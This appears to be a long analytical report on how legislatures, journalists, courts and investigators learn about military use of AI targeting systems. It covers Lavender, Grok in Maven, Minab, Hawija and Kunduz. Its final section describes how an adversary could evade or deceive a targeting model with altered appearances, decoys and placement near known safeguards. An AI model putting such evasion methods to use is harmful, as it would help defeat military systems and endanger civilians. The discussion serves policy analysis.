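In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee drafted much more detailed rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection and let human operators supervise and stop them. The department would create a central store of information on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

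The records would be especially valuable after a strike, because a committee could subpoena them. The stored incidents could show whether one mistake was part of a pattern. But several of the requirements, such as a way to take manual control, suit a drone better than a program that recommends targets. If the final rules apply only to weapons, investigators will still depend on whatever records the department chooses to keep for systems like Maven.

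The draft urged the department to "maximize uses" of AI and largely endorsed its plans for autonomous weapons. It also gave testing duties to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds. A legislature can demand realistic tests, but it will get poor information if the testing office lacks the money to run them.

The less detailed House draft would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end a use of force. That requirement addresses the problem of many hands more directly than a technical standard would, although it covers only people near the end of the process.

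In a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump had meanwhile ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. Under the 2024 act, the department must tell the defense committees about each change, but the committees cannot block it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write parts of the directive into law and let the rules expire after a year or two unless it renews them. Members would then have to look at the evidence again, and the department could explain which rules had caused problems in operations.

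Committee drafts can change a lot in negotiations. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a compromise text on 8 December. The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026) reports that negotiators left out limits on the war with Iran, even though Congress was still waiting for findings on the war's best-known civilian deaths.

### What changes in January 2027

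Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. The Associated Press reported on 11 November that they had 255 of the 435 House seats and could have 56 of the 100 in the Senate once counting was complete. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which hearings to hold. They will also be able to issue subpoenas, which they could use to seek the answers their members requested in letters about Minab.

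CNA's *Hegseth vows to keep fighting from Pentagon, defends Iran war* (2026) reports that Democrats have promised to investigate Hegseth and his handling of the Pentagon. They could subpoena the unpublished findings on Minab, the target's file and the log of any warnings. They could also call Palantir to testify about what its software displays when an entry is old. The department's second annual report on autonomous weapons is due on 31 December 2026 and the steering committee's report a month later, so the new chairs will have material to ask about almost immediately.

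A subpoena does not guarantee an answer. The White House has warned that the planned investigations may amount to "blatant criminality". Todd Blanche, the attorney general, was more conciliatory, saying the government would keep working with Congress, "whether it's through subpoenas or letters". If an official defies a subpoena, the House can vote to hold them in contempt. The Justice Department, which is part of the same administration, then decides whether to prosecute. The House can also sue to enforce the subpoena itself, but the case might outlast the two-year Congress.

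Withholding money may work better, because the department needs new appropriations every year. Both chambers could agree to hold back part of its budget until it delivers the Minab findings. Trump could veto the bill, but that would also block the funding in it. New reporting laws would also need his signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

A simple majority of the House could impeach Hegseth. Removing him would take two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all of them vote, so even with 56 seats Democrats would need 11 Republicans. Even without a conviction, impeachment might lead to a public trial with witnesses and documents, but members would have to decide whether that would get them more information than an ordinary investigation. They will also have to divide their time between military AI and other subjects Democrats want to examine, including Trump's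 building projects in Washington and his cryptocurrency dealings.

### Britain: rules without a list of systems

The British Parliament votes on defence spending in broad totals and does not approve individual weapons contracts. No British law resembles section 1066, so members depend mainly on questions, select committees and what the Ministry of Defence decides to publish.

In 2023 the House of Lords set up a special committee on AI in weapon systems. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, published that December, argued that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible". The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, ensure human control throughout a system's life and prohibit AI in nuclear command and control. It also found the Ministry of Defence's procurement especially weak on software and data, the parts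 of an AI system that change most often.

The committee argued that Parliament needs information early enough to anticipate problems and enough time to debate them. It accepted that some details must stay secret but thought that Parliament already had ways of handling sensitive material. It did not want ministers to use secrecy to avoid accountability.

In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. It promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control but did not rule out all use of AI in the systems around them. It supported parliamentary scrutiny in general terms but did not propose a law requiring ministers to report regularly on the systems in use. Such a report would be difficult to write without a definition, because officials could disagree about which weapons to include.

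In November 2024 the ministry published Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), a directive on "dependable" AI in defence. It turns the ministry's ethical principles into duties for the people who develop, buy and use AI. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks throughout a project. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Unlike the American directive, JSP 936 covers AI across defence, including decision-support systems.

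Members of Parliament can use JSP 936 to ask better questions, such as who the responsible officer for a targeting system is or whether a team repeated its risk assessment after an update. But the directive creates duties inside the ministry, and members can't learn from it which systems have passed or failed an assessment, or what happened when forces used them. In June 2025 the government announced more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors and weapons by 2027. Members can therefore see the project's budget and the general rules for it before they know much about how its software performs.

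The APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2025) summarises a session at which officers, company executives and an ethicist gave evidence to an all-party parliamentary group, an informal body that cannot compel witnesses. It recommends publishing general rules ("transparency of doctrine") rather than code. This is a reasonable choice between the two, since few legislators could use the code. But a committee would also need test results, incident counts and a list of systems to judge whether the doctrine works.

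Parliament also struggles to learn about harm after strikes have taken place. British aircraft took part for years in the air campaign against the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria, but as late as 2023 the Ministry of Defence acknowledged only one civilian death from its strikes, a figure that outside researchers found hard to believe. An AI system could likewise have an excellent official record because nobody looked hard for its victims.

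### Germany: a vote on each large contract

The German parliament, the Bundestag, gets involved much earlier. Under a practice dating from the early 1980s, the defence ministry must submit any contract worth more than €25 million to the budget committee before signing it. The committee receives a paper describing the purchase, its cost and its timetable, and can reject the contract or attach conditions. The rule applies to software as well as to tanks, whether or not the product is labelled autonomous.

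The committee used this power on loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive onto a target. Some use AI to recognise the target or to keep following it when the enemy jams their signals. In February 2026 the committee approved first orders from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence, together worth more than €500 million. Members had asked about the American investor Peter Thiel's stake in Stark and the size of possible follow-on orders. According to German press reports, they limited how much the ministry could spend under the contracts without coming back to the committee.

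This process gives members influence before the weapons are used. They learned the suppliers' names, the price and the number of weapons, and they could have refused approval. But their best-known objections were about money and ownership. They do not automatically learn from the approval process how often the software confuses a bus with an armoured vehicle, or how well an operator can spot the mistake. Members can ask the ministry about test results without understanding neural networks. In autumn 2025, for example, the *Financial Times* reported that Stark's drones had missed their targets in all four attempts at trials with British and German forces.

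The number of contracts also limits scrutiny. The committee dealt with 97 of these papers in 2024, and in December 2025 it approved about 30 contracts worth roughly €50 billion at a single meeting. Eight hours spent on nothing else would have allowed 16 minutes per contract. Members and their staff also read the papers beforehand, but this still leaves little time to judge test data on an AI weapon. A supplier might also update how a drone recognises targets without a new contract large enough to need approval.

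The Bundestag also has strong powers to investigate harm. Its defence committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, and must do so if a quarter of its members demand it. It used this power after a US air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed dozens of civilians in September 2009. A German colonel had called in the strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had captured. Franz Josef Jung, the defence minister at the time, initially denied that any civilians had been killed. In November, after he had moved to another ministry, a newspaper revealed that the military had known more, and he resigned from the government.

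The Kunduz strike involved no AI, and the press uncovered the important facts before the German inquiry began. But the inquiry gave the opposition the right to call witnesses and see files, a right that American Democrats lacked after Minab. In Germany, a governing majority cannot block such an investigation just by voting against it.

### The Netherlands: a wrong answer to the right question

On the night of 2 June 2015, a Dutch F-16 bombed a building in Hawija, Iraq, where the Islamic State group made car bombs. The explosives inside caused a much larger blast that destroyed the surrounding neighbourhood and killed at least 70 civilians. No AI system chose the target, so the case shows how a parliament can fail to get the facts even when there is no complicated software to explain.

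By mid-June, the Dutch defence ministry had learned from US Central Command that reports of civilian deaths were credible. Later that month Hennis, the defence minister, told parliament that Dutch strikes had caused no known civilian casualties. In 2018 the ministry acknowledged that a few of its strikes might have killed civilians, but did not say where or when. Parliament learned about the Dutch role in Hawija only in October 2019, when the newspaper *NRC* and the broadcaster *NOS* reported it.

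Ank Bijleveld, by then defence minister, confirmed the reports in November 2019 and admitted that her predecessor, Hennis, had misinformed parliament. Bijleveld narrowly survived a vote of no confidence proposed by opposition parties. She resigned in 2021, but over the evacuation from Kabul. Hennis had left office long before the truth about Hawija came out, so parliament could no longer remove the minister who had given the wrong answer.

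A commission under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, reported in January 2025, almost ten years after the strike. It found that the Netherlands had relied heavily on American intelligence and knew too little about how its allies developed targets. It also criticised the defence ministry for giving parliament incorrect and incomplete information. The ministry had told the commission that video of the strike no longer existed, but found the footage on a military server two months after the report.

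AI could make each of these problems worse. A small ally may receive a target from a larger country's software and know little about how the software produced it. The ally's minister would then have to answer to parliament for a recommendation that nobody in the ministry could reconstruct. The lost video also shows that traceability requires more than keeping records. Someone independent has to be able to search for them, because otherwise the ministry can tell an inquiry in good faith that they are gone.

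### What legislators knew, and when

The next table compares how information about harms reached the legislatures of the four countries. The harms are not equivalent, and only Minab involved a campaign in which forces used AI widely.

| Country | What legislators can learn before use | What they learned after harm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Budgets, and lists of reviewed autonomous weapons; little about the performance of targeting software | Minab: that an investigation existed, but not its findings after nine months; the press supplied most of the detail |
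| United Kingdom | Broad budgets and the rules in JSP 936; no regular list of AI systems | Air campaign in Iraq and Syria: one acknowledged civilian death by 2023 |
| Germany | Supplier, price and quantity for each contract above €25 million | Kunduz, 2009: early denials, then press reports and an inquiry with access to files |
| Netherlands | The general terms of a military mission, which the government sends to parliament | Hawija: a wrong answer within weeks, and confirmation after more than four years |

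Germany gives its legislators the most say over purchases, and the United States has the most detailed reporting laws on autonomous weapons. Neither arrangement regularly produces information on how systems perform in use. The most important disclosures about Minab, Kunduz and Hawija came through journalists, and ministers confirmed those about Kunduz and Hawija only when denial had become difficult.

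When legislators learn something matters as much as what they learn. If they find out about a system's error rate before a purchase, they can ask for more tests or refuse to fund it. After a strike, they can only investigate and assign blame, and in the Dutch case the person to blame had already left.

### A lack of expertise or a lack of will?

People who study these failures often say legislators do not understand the technology. In the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from a 2025 book, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks writes that Congress was "woefully undereducated about AI", at least before mid-2023. She argues that committees have persistently struggled to oversee technically complex secret programmes, even when they gain access to them. The British all-party group also lists limited AI literacy among decision-makers as a problem.

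Congress wrote its reporting laws around autonomous weapons while decision-support systems were already spreading through the armed forces. Members who understood targeting better might have noticed the gap. Understanding the technology also helps committees judge test plans and contractors' claims about accuracy.

But executive officials often don't understand AI well either. Deeks quotes staff of the National Security Commission on AI, who said that many officials they interviewed would "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". Congress can also hire or borrow expertise, and it already has some. The Senate draft for 2027 shows that the committee knows quite well what it needs, since the draft asks for records of target selection data, realistic testing and a store of near misses.

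The Dutch parliament needed to know whether a Dutch bomb had killed civilians in Hawija, and the defence ministry already had good reason to think it had. That question did not require technical knowledge, and neither did the most important unanswered questions about Minab, such as whether a person had verified the target.

Lack of will explains more of the American record. The party that controlled Congress in 2026 could have issued subpoenas or withheld money over Minab, but it did neither in a way that produced the findings. Partisan indifference is only part of the explanation. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes both chambers' drafts as efforts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted AI rules written largely by Democrats. Members seem to have found it easier to agree on rules for future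 systems than to confront their own president's officials about a past strike.

Legislators who are determined to oversee the military can still fail if the ministry controls the information. Dutch members of parliament asked about civilian deaths but had no independent way to check the reply. Deeks describes a related problem in the United States, where Congress often struggles to get access to secret programmes. Proposals for new oversight bodies are meant to address this by giving someone outside the ministry direct access to the records.

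Expertise therefore probably matters most before a system enters service, when legislators decide what tests and records to demand. After a strike, they mainly need access to the files and a majority, or a protected minority, willing to use it. The new Congress offers a rough test. If its committees subpoena the Minab findings and receive them within a few months, the earlier delay will seem mostly due to a lack of will. If a determined majority demands them and the department still refuses, the larger problem will be Congress's limited power to make it comply.

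## How else does the public learn how armed forces use AI?

Journalists uncovered most of what legislators later learned about Minab, Kunduz and Hawija, usually because an insider had talked to them. Other facts about military AI have emerged through a lawsuit over air pollution, a company's dispute with the Pentagon and the work of people who study bomb sites remotely. Freedom-of-information laws have revealed very little about AI in targeting.

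### Officers who talked about Lavender and the Gospel

On 30 November 2023, almost eight weeks into the war in Gaza, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the army was using an AI system called Habsora ("the Gospel") to help choose buildings to bomb. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, the report described the system as generating targets "almost automatically", and a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory".

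Four months later, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) described a second system, which picks out people. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said that in the first weeks the army didn't require officers to check why the system had chosen someone or to look at the underlying intelligence. An officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man. The army knew that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10% of cases.

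If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This estimate is rough because outsiders don't know what the army counted as an error or how many of the 37,000 it attacked. A 20-second check of the kind the officer described could reveal that the system had wrongly marked a woman, but not that a man it had marked had no link to any armed group.

Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, explain how such a system could work. Lavender scores each person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to, or be close to, a militant group. It uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which engineers start with data on a few confirmed militants and treat everyone else as unknown. The model then scores people by how closely their phone use, movements, contacts and other data resemble those of the confirmed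 militants. Because the engineers have no matching set of confirmed civilians, they cannot easily measure how often the model wrongly flags a civilian.

Somebody then has to choose the minimum score that makes a person a target. Suppose 10,000 people scored at least 80 and 30,000 scored at least 60. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 would add 20,000 targets without any new evidence about any of them. Even if a technical explanation showed why a particular man scored 63, only a commander could explain why that score was enough to make him a target.

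Woodcock and Rehak credit journalists for much of what they know about the data Lavender uses, so their account does not independently confirm the leaks. It does make them easier to understand.

The Israeli military rejected much of the story. In a statement that The Guardian published in full, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures required a separate assessment of the expected harm to civilians. A few days later, a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024).

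The military and the officers therefore agree that Lavender exists and that analysts use it when they look for targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two sides disagree about whether Lavender scores people and how carefully anyone checks the results. Both could be telling the truth about the checks, because the military mainly described its rules and the officers described what they did. Logs of how long each analyst spent on each target would do much to settle the disagreement about checks. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military gives access to its systems.

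The Israeli army's own figures support the reports about the volume of targets. According to *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day. That total is more than twice the number attacked in the whole 51-day war of 2014, but it doesn't show how many of the targets came from software.

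Ben Daniel also relays an account from the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth* of a cabinet discussion 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu reportedly said. Ben Daniel, a strong critic of the war, argues that AI helped supply the additional targets. The timing fits this argument, but the account is second-hand and doesn't show that the exchange changed how officers used Lavender. If the account is accurate, an elected politician pressed for more targets, which no study of the software would have revealed.

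In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released a documentary based on testimony from people involved in the bombing. They introduced the film, named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, in *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* observed that Israel condemned the film before almost anyone had seen it. In October the military issued a detailed reply, in which it denied letting AI select targets or approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths, as Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

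The journalist Fabian (2026) also criticized the film, objecting in the Hebrew commentary *The Claims of the Film "NAZA" Against the IDF Are Serious. So Are Its Journalistic Failures* that the 24 witnesses included dubious sources and that the film took material out of context. According to Maariv's *After the IDF's Response*, *The Guardian* replied that the investigation drew on classified documents and more than 100 sources. So many sources make it unlikely that a few disgruntled officers invented the story. But Abraham is behind both the Lavender report and the film, and nobody independent of the army has inspected the system.

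No Israeli court or parliamentary committee appears to have published findings on Lavender. The clearest consequence of this line of reporting was Microsoft's decision to cut off some of the services it provided to an Israeli intelligence unit. In August 2025 *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft investigated and cut off the services seven weeks after the report.

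### A pollution case that revealed the use of Grok

In April 2026 the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that it runs gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without the permits required by the Clean Air Act. The turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre used for xAI's chatbot Grok. On 15 June the Department of Justice asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the lawsuit, which it said threatened national security.

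To support the request, the government submitted a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, quotes him as writing that the Pentagon relies on a version of Grok called the Grok Gov Model. The military had deployed it in the Maven Smart System to support missions "including targeting". Ynet's *Pentagon used Musk’s Grok AI to fire thousands of missiles at Iran* calls this the first explicit acknowledgement by a senior US official that the military had used an AI chatbot in the strikes on Iran.

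Common Dreams and Ynet went further than Stanley did, crediting Grok with helping US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours. Stanley credited Maven as a whole in the passage quoted by the news agency AFP in Space War's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. AFP also noted that Maven had originally run on Anthropic's Claude, and that the government had acknowledged in March that it was still using Claude in the war. The quoted passages therefore show that Grok was part of Maven by mid-June and that the military used it for targeting, but not which model did what in the first four days of the war.

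Common Dreams pointed out that Stanley named none of the 2,000 targets. The published extracts also don't show whether Grok summarised reports, ranked targets or proposed new ones, or how often it was wrong. Stanley was writing under oath, so he had good reason not to invent anything, but he also had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok, because the government wanted to keep the turbines running. He said limits on xAI's energy supply would severely affect the tools that depend on the model.

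In March, House Democrats asked what part AI played in selecting targets. *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026), published the same month by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, summarised her letter to Hegseth about the model's safeguards. Three months later, the department voluntarily answered some of these questions while trying to persuade a judge in a case about smog.

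The disclosure did not achieve what the government wanted. On 19 October Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled that it had no power to end the lawsuit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP to establish that power, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026). At the end of the month Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026).

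None of this has produced more information about targeting. Brown has to decide whether the turbines needed permits, which doesn't require knowing whether Grok's recommendations were good. In Congress, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand was working on a bill to ensure that only human commanders make life-and-death decisions, but it would not change anything at the Pentagon unless it passed.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

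Companies know a lot about what they have sold to the military but rarely discuss the terms. Anthropic's terms became public because negotiations broke down. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* describes a dispute over a $200 million contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was willing to let the military use Claude as it saw fit, except to power autonomous weapons or to spy on Americans. The Pentagon said it did not want to do either, but the two sides could not agree on wording that would bind it if its plans changed.

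At the end of February the government ended its contracts with Anthropic. Hegseth designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had previously reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries, such as China's Huawei. The next day, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. But the Pentagon had allowed six months for the changeover, so it kept using Claude every day in Iran.

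Anthropic sued in March. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

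The dispute showed the public that some of the limits on military AI were in a supplier's contract, without approval from Congress or voters. It also showed that such limits can easily disappear, because the government can buy from another company if one insists on a condition. If a company could enforce a condition by changing or withdrawing its model, the appeals court's reasoning gives the government grounds to treat that power as a threat.

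The public learned much less about what Claude had done. Channel 4 News reports that US forces used it in Iran and in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A source close to Anthropic said Claude did not draw up lists of targets, which conflicts with earlier press reports that Claude, inside Maven, had suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The source may have meant that Claude only analysed information that other software turned into a list. Outsiders cannot tell without the records. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in distancing itself from the strike on the school.

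Mariarosaria Taddeo, a professor of digital ethics and defence technology at Oxford, told Channel 4 News that neither Amodei nor the department should set the moral limits on AI in war, because that is a matter for international humanitarian law. Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him, and another chief executive could drop the conditions to win a contract. A company that refuses to sell can alert the public to a problem, but it cannot decide for the public how the country should fight.

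Her alternative does not cover the whole dispute, though, because the law of war does not govern how a government monitors its own citizens in peacetime. American legislators would have to set that limit. She also says that AI seems to fall into a grey area of the existing rules. Until legislators or treaties fill the gap, the only conditions may be those a company sets. That is a reason for a company to keep them, even though they are not a form of democratic control.

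### Freedom-of-information requests

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency normally has 20 working days to reply, though difficult requests can take years. It can withhold records under nine exemptions, and four of them cover most of what a person would want to know about a targeting system:

- Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, which would usually include a system's error rate in combat.
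- Exemption 3 protects whatever another law makes secret. One such law covers "critical infrastructure security information" held by the Department of Defense.
- Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential business information, such as a supplier's technical documents. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency need not show that releasing the information would substantially harm the company's competitive position.
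- Exemption 5 protects internal deliberations, which can include a draft evaluation or a memo warning that a system is not ready.

An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that it has any records at all.

The public learned more about Google's work on Project Maven from the company's employees than through public records law. Google's part in the project became public in 2018, when employees who objected to it talked to reporters, although they had no legal right to disclose anything. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and Google decided not to renew the contract. When requesters asked the Pentagon for its records of Google's work, it reportedly found about 5,000 pages and withheld all of them under an exemption for critical infrastructure security information.

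Requesters have had more success with records about policy. The National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, advised Congress and the president. It argued that the Freedom of Information Act did not apply to it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and a federal judge ruled in December 2019 that the act did apply. The commission had to release documents and, after a second ruling, open its meetings. People could then follow how it developed its advice, but they learned little about any particular weapon.

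Reporters can also expose harm through records requests and lawsuits, given enough time and money. In 2017, the reporter Azmat Khan began asking for the US military's assessments of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. *The New York Times* had to sue for them and eventually obtained more than 1,300, which it used for a series in December 2021. The files described misidentified targets and poor intelligence, but none recorded a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action. According to ProPublica, the series and the 2021 strike in Kabul prompted the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm.

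The series appeared nearly five years after the first requests. Someone who requested the Minab files in March 2026 and met the same resistance could expect to publish in about 2031, by which time the people who approved the strike might well have retired.

### Working from the bomb site

Outside investigators start with the evidence of a strike, such as videos and weapon fragments. They locate a video by comparing its buildings, roads and hills with satellite images, and they can often estimate the time from shadows. They identify a weapon from its shape in flight or from markings on fragments. Bellingcat authenticated the video from Minab in this way eight days after the attack, while the US government was still blaming Iran.

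Airwars works on a larger scale. Its researchers collect reports of civilian deaths from local media, social media and relatives, mostly in the local language, and store copies in case the originals disappear. They group the reports by incident, look for names and locations, and record a minimum and a maximum number of deaths. They then grade the evidence. A death is "confirmed" only if the armed force responsible accepts it. "Fair" means at least two credible sources reported the incident and the force was probably operating nearby. "Weak" usually means there was only one source. If sources blame different forces, Airwars classes the incident as "contested".

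These methods can test some claims about AI indirectly. Abraham's sources told him that the army systematically bombed suspects at home, usually at night when their families were there. In a study of the first 25 days of the war in Gaza, Airwars documented 606 incidents that killed at least 5,139 civilians, and found that more than nine in ten of the women and children had died in residential buildings. This fits what the officers said, but it would also fit a campaign without Lavender, because many families were sheltering at home and the army had other reasons to bomb buildings. The damage itself does not show whether an analyst or a program found the target.

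Investigators also depend on evidence getting out of conflict zones. ProPublica reports that the US-based Human Rights Activists News Agency had counted more than 1,200 civilian deaths in the early days of the Iran war but was still checking hundreds more, partly because of the internet blackout. In September 2025 the US military announced an attack in north-eastern Somalia aimed at an arms dealer for the militant group al-Shabaab. Villagers said the missile had killed Omar Abdullahi, an elder known for mediating between clans. The military released no details, citing operational security. Outsiders could report the villagers' account but could not find out what was in the target's file or whether software had contributed to it.

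### Speed, reliability and luck

The table compares the channels using the cases above.

| Channel | Time until the public knew | Reliability | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | About eight weeks for the Gospel, six months for Lavender | Detailed accounts from several insiders, but no independent inspection of the systems | Officers willing to risk punishment, and reporters they trusted |
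| Litigation | Three and a half months after the first strikes on Iran | A sworn statement, but from a party that chose what to include | An unrelated lawsuit that the government wanted to stop |
| Company disputes | Around the start of the Iran war | Good on the disputed terms, poor on how the military used the model | Failed negotiations and a company prepared to lose business |
| Freedom of information | Nearly five years for the casualty files, never for the Maven records | Authentic documents, often incomplete | Money for lawyers more than chance |
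| Outside investigators | Eight days for the Minab video, over a year for the Gaza study | Strong on weapons, places and victims, but weak on software | Surviving footage and witnesses who could reach the internet |

The public learns little about decisions from the faster channels, and the channel with the best documents is far too slow to influence a war. Combining channels helps, as in the case of the school in Minab, where neither investigators nor officials could have given the full account alone. Investigators showed within days that an American missile had struck beside the school, which made official denials harder to believe, and officials later told reporters about the database.

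Governments and companies may also disclose less in future. After the reaction to Stanley's statement, Justice Department lawyers may ask to submit the next such statement under seal. Other suppliers have seen what happened to Anthropic and may keep their objections private. More than 600 Google employees have demanded that the company not provide AI for classified military work, according to AFP, but Google could respond by telling fewer people about such projects.

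These cases are also a poor sample of how armed forces use AI. In most of them, somebody was unhappy enough to talk, sue or walk away from a contract. If no employee, supplier or nearby resident objects to a system, it could be as inaccurate as Lavender reportedly was without the public learning that it exists. All the AI systems discussed here belong to the United States or Israel, where reporters and courts have at least some freedom to examine what the military does. Very little comparable information has come out of China or Russia, but that doesn't show that their forces use AI more carefully.

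## How much secrecy is justified, and who can check what stays secret?

Leaks, lawsuits and failed negotiations give the public a haphazard picture of military AI. Governments could choose more deliberately what to publish, and let people with security clearances inspect the rest. Both tasks are harder with AI than with most military secrets, because an inspector cleared to see a system may still be unable to understand it.

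### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, named this problem in her book *The Double Black Box* (2025). The outer box is the secrecy around national security, which keeps most people from learning about a system. The inner box is the AI, which even people with every clearance may be unable to explain.

Government lawyers are an important check on military operations because courts seldom review them. In the excerpt that the Miller Center published, Deeks explains that lawyers may be unable to trace the data behind a model, especially one that a contractor trained. A lawyer might then approve an operation unaware that the government collected some of the data without a required warrant. Some treaties and statutes assume that a person will make certain judgements, so lawyers must also decide whether software may make them. Engineers,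 often with no legal training, settle questions with legal consequences, such as which outcomes a model should prioritise.

Officials have made serious mistakes even with simpler tools. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the National Security Agency's surveillance tools worked and described them incorrectly to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews surveillance in secret. Deeks expects such errors to become common with neural networks.

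Inspectors general, who audit departments from within, can read classified files but may not be able to establish who caused an error. Deeks warns of "double unaccountability" because secrecy already makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the Department of Defense or the CIA carried out a particular drone strike, and AI adds more people who might be responsible, namely those who built, trained and updated the model. Volvo avoids this problem with its self-driving cars by accepting responsibility for accidents in advance, but few others have done the same. Inspectors general also depend for their jobs on the president, who dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's.

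Congress may not know what to ask about. Faiza Patel (2025) of the Brennan Center, a legal institute, reviews Deeks's book in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*. She recounts Deeks's argument that legislators may not learn why an AI weapon failed, how autonomous it was or whether it contributed to civilian deaths. They may not even know that officials used AI to write an important intelligence report. In 1964 the White House wrongly told Congress that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers, and Congress gave President Johnson very broad authority to use force. An AI system could produce a similar false report, and officials might pass it on in good faith.

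Courts rarely hear cases about secret operations, and when they do, judges tend to defer to the government. Deeks expects the surveillance court to ask about a model's training data and error rates before it approves surveillance that relies on the model. Patel isn't sure it would, and suggests that Congress require this information in the application. But no American court has a comparable role in approving military targets.

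*Virginia Law Weekly*'s "Panel Discusses Professor Deeks's New Book, The Double Black Box" reports that Martin Lederman, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked whether a generally accurate AI system differs in kind from the secret techniques that intelligence agencies already use. The objection is reasonable, since a president who acts on an informant's report can't examine the informant's thinking either. But the comparison assumes that somebody has measured the system's accuracy, which outsiders usually can't confirm. An AI system can also supply a thousand names in a day, which an informant can't. The need for new oversight may therefore come as much from the scale of these systems as from their opacity.

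### Why some secrecy is justified

An enemy who understands a targeting system can exploit it in at least three ways.

An enemy with a copy of a military AI model can work out how to evade it. Suppose the model distinguishes missile launchers from ordinary trucks. The enemy can calculate which changes to a launcher's appearance would make the model classify it as a truck, test the new paint scheme on a computer, and use it in the next battle. Without a copy, the enemy has to experiment with real launchers and may lose some of them.

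An enemy can deceive a targeting system. If phone signals and parked vehicles raise a building's score, the enemy could use a few phones and old trucks to make the attacker waste an expensive missile on an empty warehouse. The same decoys could lead the attacker to strike an occupied block of flats, kill civilians and take the blame. The enemy could also exploit safeguards. If it knew that a system never recommended buildings near a playground, it might put a command post beside one.

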